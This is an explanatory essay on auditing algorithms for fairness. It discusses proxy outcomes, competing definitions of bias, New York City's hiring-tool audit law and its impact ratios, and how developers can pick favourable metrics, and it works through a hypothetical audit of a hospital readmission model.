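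It is useful to compare the direction of the likely recording error with the direction of the recorded gap. Doctors tend to underdiagnose disadvantaged groups, yet recorded diabetes is more common among Black patients than among white patients. Missing diagnoses would make that gap look smaller, so they can't have created it. This comparison doesn't help with marijuana arrests, where the likely error and the recorded gap are in the same direction.

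The other panel began in 2020, when Congress wrote to a federal health agency to ask about racial bias in clinical algorithms. The agency commissioned a review of the evidence and, with other federal bodies, recruited nine people to write principles. The panel agreed on five after a two-day public meeting and a further round of comments. *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, 2023) describes these principles, which cover equity, transparency, work with patients and communities, open discussion of trade-offs, and accountability. They apply from problem formulation, the first phase of an algorithm's life, when developers decide what problem it should address and which outcomes have priority. The panel also advises developers to validate an algorithm for the specific purpose it will serve.

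The panels define bias differently, and the difference matters when the outcome is a proxy. Chin and colleagues consider an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. GUIDE's definition compares predicted risk with the observed outcome. A spending score that is calibrated to spending in every group is therefore unbiased by GUIDE's definition, even if Black patients are sicker than other patients with the same score. GUIDE covers that problem in a separate item on label bias. The score is biased by Chin and colleagues' definition, but an assessor can't apply that definition without measuring need.

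Both documents rest largely on expert judgement. Chin and colleagues say the published evidence was limited, and neither panel tested whether hospitals that follow its advice treat patients more fairly.

### Which groups to compare

How a system will be used also affects which groups an assessor should compare. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, most often sex, race or ethnicity. None compared people with and without disabilities, or patients by how well they spoke English.

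The researchers then interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care, and identified 11 groups that might be at risk. For a tool that discourages unnecessary blood tests, a clinician worried about patients on blood thinners, who may need monitoring even when recent results look stable. For a tool that reads heart tracings, a developer mentioned young Black athletes, whose normal tracings can resemble those of people with a dangerous heart condition. These are concerns rather than measured harms, and they come from one health system, but an assessor who compared only broad racial groups could miss both of these patient groups.

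General-purpose language models are harder to assess, because one model may draft letters, summarise medical notes and comment on schoolwork. A general bias test might check whether the model tends to write "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers. A school that uses the model to comment on essays needs to know whether pupils who are still learning English get comments as useful as their classmates'. A model could pass the pronoun test and still give these pupils worse comments, or the reverse, so the school would have to test the comments themselves. Mahamadou and colleagues similarly warn that benchmark scores for medical AI can hide harm to subgroups, and they recommend studying failures and linking results to what happens to patients.

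### Whether fairer predictions led to better outcomes

A system can become fairer, when measured against a sound outcome, without making much difference to the people it serves. In 2022, UTICalc's developers removed race from its inputs and added the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted. Anderson and colleagues found that the gap in true positive rates between Black and non-Black children fell from 0.44 to 0.14.

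To estimate what this meant for the children, they drew a decision tree that covered the catheter, the urine test, the antibiotics and the chance that the antibiotics would fail. They gave each possible ending a utility, a number for how good it is, and calculated

expected utility = sum over endings of (probability of the ending) × (utility of the ending)

With the new version, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, while 8 of 180 non-Black children gained one and 35 lost one. Yet the gap in expected utility was small to begin with, and its fall from 0.015 to 0.007 was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the predictions had become fairer but the outcomes had not.

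There are reasons to doubt the numbers behind this conclusion. The utilities come from medical bills, such as $900 for an emergency visit without a catheter and $1,300 for a visit with one. They include no separate value for the pain of a catheter, and they count an untreated infection only as the cost of another visit and more antibiotics. Spending is therefore another proxy outcome, used here in place of children's welfare. The statistics are also puzzling. The fall in the utility gap is about three times its reported standard deviation, which would normally be significant, but the paper gives a p-value of 0.44. The fall in the true positive rate gap is only twice its standard deviation, but its p-value is below 0.0001.

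The approach is still useful because it requires the assessor to state what happens after a prediction and how much each result matters. Other people can then dispute those values, which they can't do when the assessor reports only a gap in error rates.

### What audit rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known fairness audit rule in force. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law requiring companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use automated tools to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must have had each tool audited within the past year.

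DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. In the rule's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives a ratio of 0.84. This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio, and the rule sets no passing mark.

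The rule doesn't require data on any outcome, such as how well people later did the job. One of its examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor has to report how each group scored, but nobody has to show that culture fit is related to good work.

The calculation can also fail to reflect the decision the employer makes. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25. An employer who has never used the tool may also rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if those employers were hiring for different jobs.

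Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But stricter enforcement of the same rule would produce more impact ratios without providing any information about outcomes.

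Other rules focus more on purpose, and Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) review several of them in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to describe the context in which they use a high-risk system, the groups it affects and the risks to them, although the EU has postponed these requirements. In the United States, a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology encourages organisations to document a system's intended purpose and decide whether to use it at all. But an organisation can describe a system's purpose without justifying the outcome it predicts. For example, a hospital could state that its system is meant to find patients who need extra care, even though the system predicts spending.

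California's law on Medi-Cal algorithms comes closer, because it directs developers to look beyond cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to name the proxies, explain why they represent the goal, and record who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. Their opinion piece offers no evidence of how such audits would work in practice.

### Whether context makes audits too easy to pass

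When the choice of outcome depends on how a system will be used, developers can pick one that makes their system look fair. Suppose a tool is unfair, and an audit on any one reasonable outcome has an 80% chance of detecting this. If a developer tries five outcomes and publishes only the best result, the chance that the tool passes on at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the results are independent. The chance is lower if the results tend to agree, but unless they nearly always do, it is still well above the 20% chance of passing on a single outcome.

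The target, proxy, groups, metric and threshold should be fixed in writing before anyone sees results by group, so that a developer can't search for a combination that passes. The developer could still start with an outcome that experience suggests will be favourable, so someone without a stake in the result should choose the outcome, or at least approve it, after hearing from people the system affects.

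Reporting several outcomes also helps, provided the auditor chose them in advance and publishes them all. If a tool passes on one outcome and fails on another, readers can ask which is closer to the target. When every available outcome has the same fault, agreement between them proves little, and the auditor should add a sensitivity analysis. If that analysis gives a wide range of possible results, a developer can't make it look like a clear pass by changing the proxy.

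If each system is assessed against its own outcome, people can still compare systems being considered for the same use by testing them on the same people with the same outcome. But they won't have a single fairness score for comparing, say, a hiring tool with a hospital tool. New York's impact ratios allow that kind of comparison, but only because they don't measure whether either tool selects the right people.

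A stronger objection is that a small hospital may not have the staff to justify its choice of outcome, let alone measure a better one. Chin and colleagues say that institutions with few resources should get help with validation, and Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. Where nobody can afford the work, honest auditors would report that they tested the system only on the proxy.

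### An auditor's procedure, worked through

Hospitals often use software to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four common models in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. They were concerned about the use of readmission as the outcome in all four, because it measures how much people use hospitals rather than how much care they need. None of the validation studies they found compared the models' performance for Black and white patients.

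Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients in a season and plans to send nurses to visit the 300 with the highest predicted risk of readmission.

The auditor starts with the decision, which is how to ration scarce visits. The worst error is to leave out someone a visit would have helped, so the main metric should be the true positive rate.

Next, the auditor names the target. One of the Stanford tools predicts readmission, but its purpose is to find the patients most likely to benefit from a programme that eases their return home. A patient with advancing cancer may return to hospital whatever a nurse does. She and the hospital therefore define the target as "a serious setback within 30 days that a visit could have prevented", such as an infected wound or a mix-up over medicines.

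She then asks how a setback gets into the record, and who might be missing. Staff tell her that many of the hospital's Black patients live closer to another hospital and go there in an emergency. Patients and clinicians at Stanford also worried about people who speak little English. Mahamadou and colleagues point out that these patients may be readmitted because they misunderstood their instructions, not because their illness got worse. Those readmissions would be false records if the target were worsening illness, but they are true cases under the hospital's target because a nurse with an interpreter could have prevented them. The auditor adds patients who speak little English to the groups she will compare.

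She writes down these choices and the hospital signs them before she looks at any results. The tool then runs for a season without anyone acting on its scores, so that the visits can't prevent the events she needs to count. It selects 150 white patients and 150 Black patients. The hospital's records show that 120 white patients were readmitted, 60 of whom the tool had selected, and that 100 Black patients were readmitted, 50 of whom it had selected. To keep the numbers simple, suppose every readmission was a preventable setback.

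The auditor's team phones patients who were not readmitted, using interpreters where necessary, to find setbacks that the hospital's records miss. For each setback a patient reports, a nurse who doesn't know the patient's race or score judges whether a visit could have prevented it.

| Patients with no readmission on record | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the tool | 90 | 100 |
| Setbacks found by phoning all of them | 6 | 20 |
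| Not selected | 790 | 800 |
| Setbacks found by phoning a random half | 12 | 40 |
| Estimated setbacks among all those not selected | 24 | 80 |

Adding these to the readmissions changes the verdict.

| Metric | White, on record | Black, on record | White, with calls | Black, with calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Share with a setback | 12% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
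| True positive rate | 50% | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| Share of selections correct | 40% | 33% | 44% | 47% |

On the hospital's records, the tool passes on the main metric and, if anything, seems to select too many Black patients. With the calls included, it misses a larger share of the Black patients whom a visit would have helped. This happens because the tool counts past stays at this hospital, so people who usually go elsewhere get low scores. Their later setbacks are also missing from the hospital's records.

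The auditor then checks how easily the finding could be wrong. Because the team phoned only half of the patients the tool didn't select, the true positive rate could, by chance, be anywhere from about 41% to 47% for white patients and 32% to 38% for Black patients, but these ranges don't overlap. Some people also won't answer the phone. Suppose one in five of those not selected don't answer, and the estimates above come from the people who did. If Black patients who didn't answer had setbacks at the same rate as those who did, about 27% of the white patients who didn't answer would need to have had a setback for the gap to disappear, compared with 3% of the white patients who did answer, which is possible but unlikely.

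In her report, she gives the results for both outcomes and the ranges, and states that they apply to choosing 300 patients from this hospital for home visits. She recommends getting the other hospital's records, adding them to both the tool's inputs and the outcome, and repeating the audit before the visits begin.

A few months later, the hospital's bed manager asks to use the same score to forecast how many beds returning patients will fill. The auditor has to reconsider the target, which is now readmission to this hospital. The hospital's records of that outcome are complete, so the low scores of patients who go elsewhere are no longer a fault.
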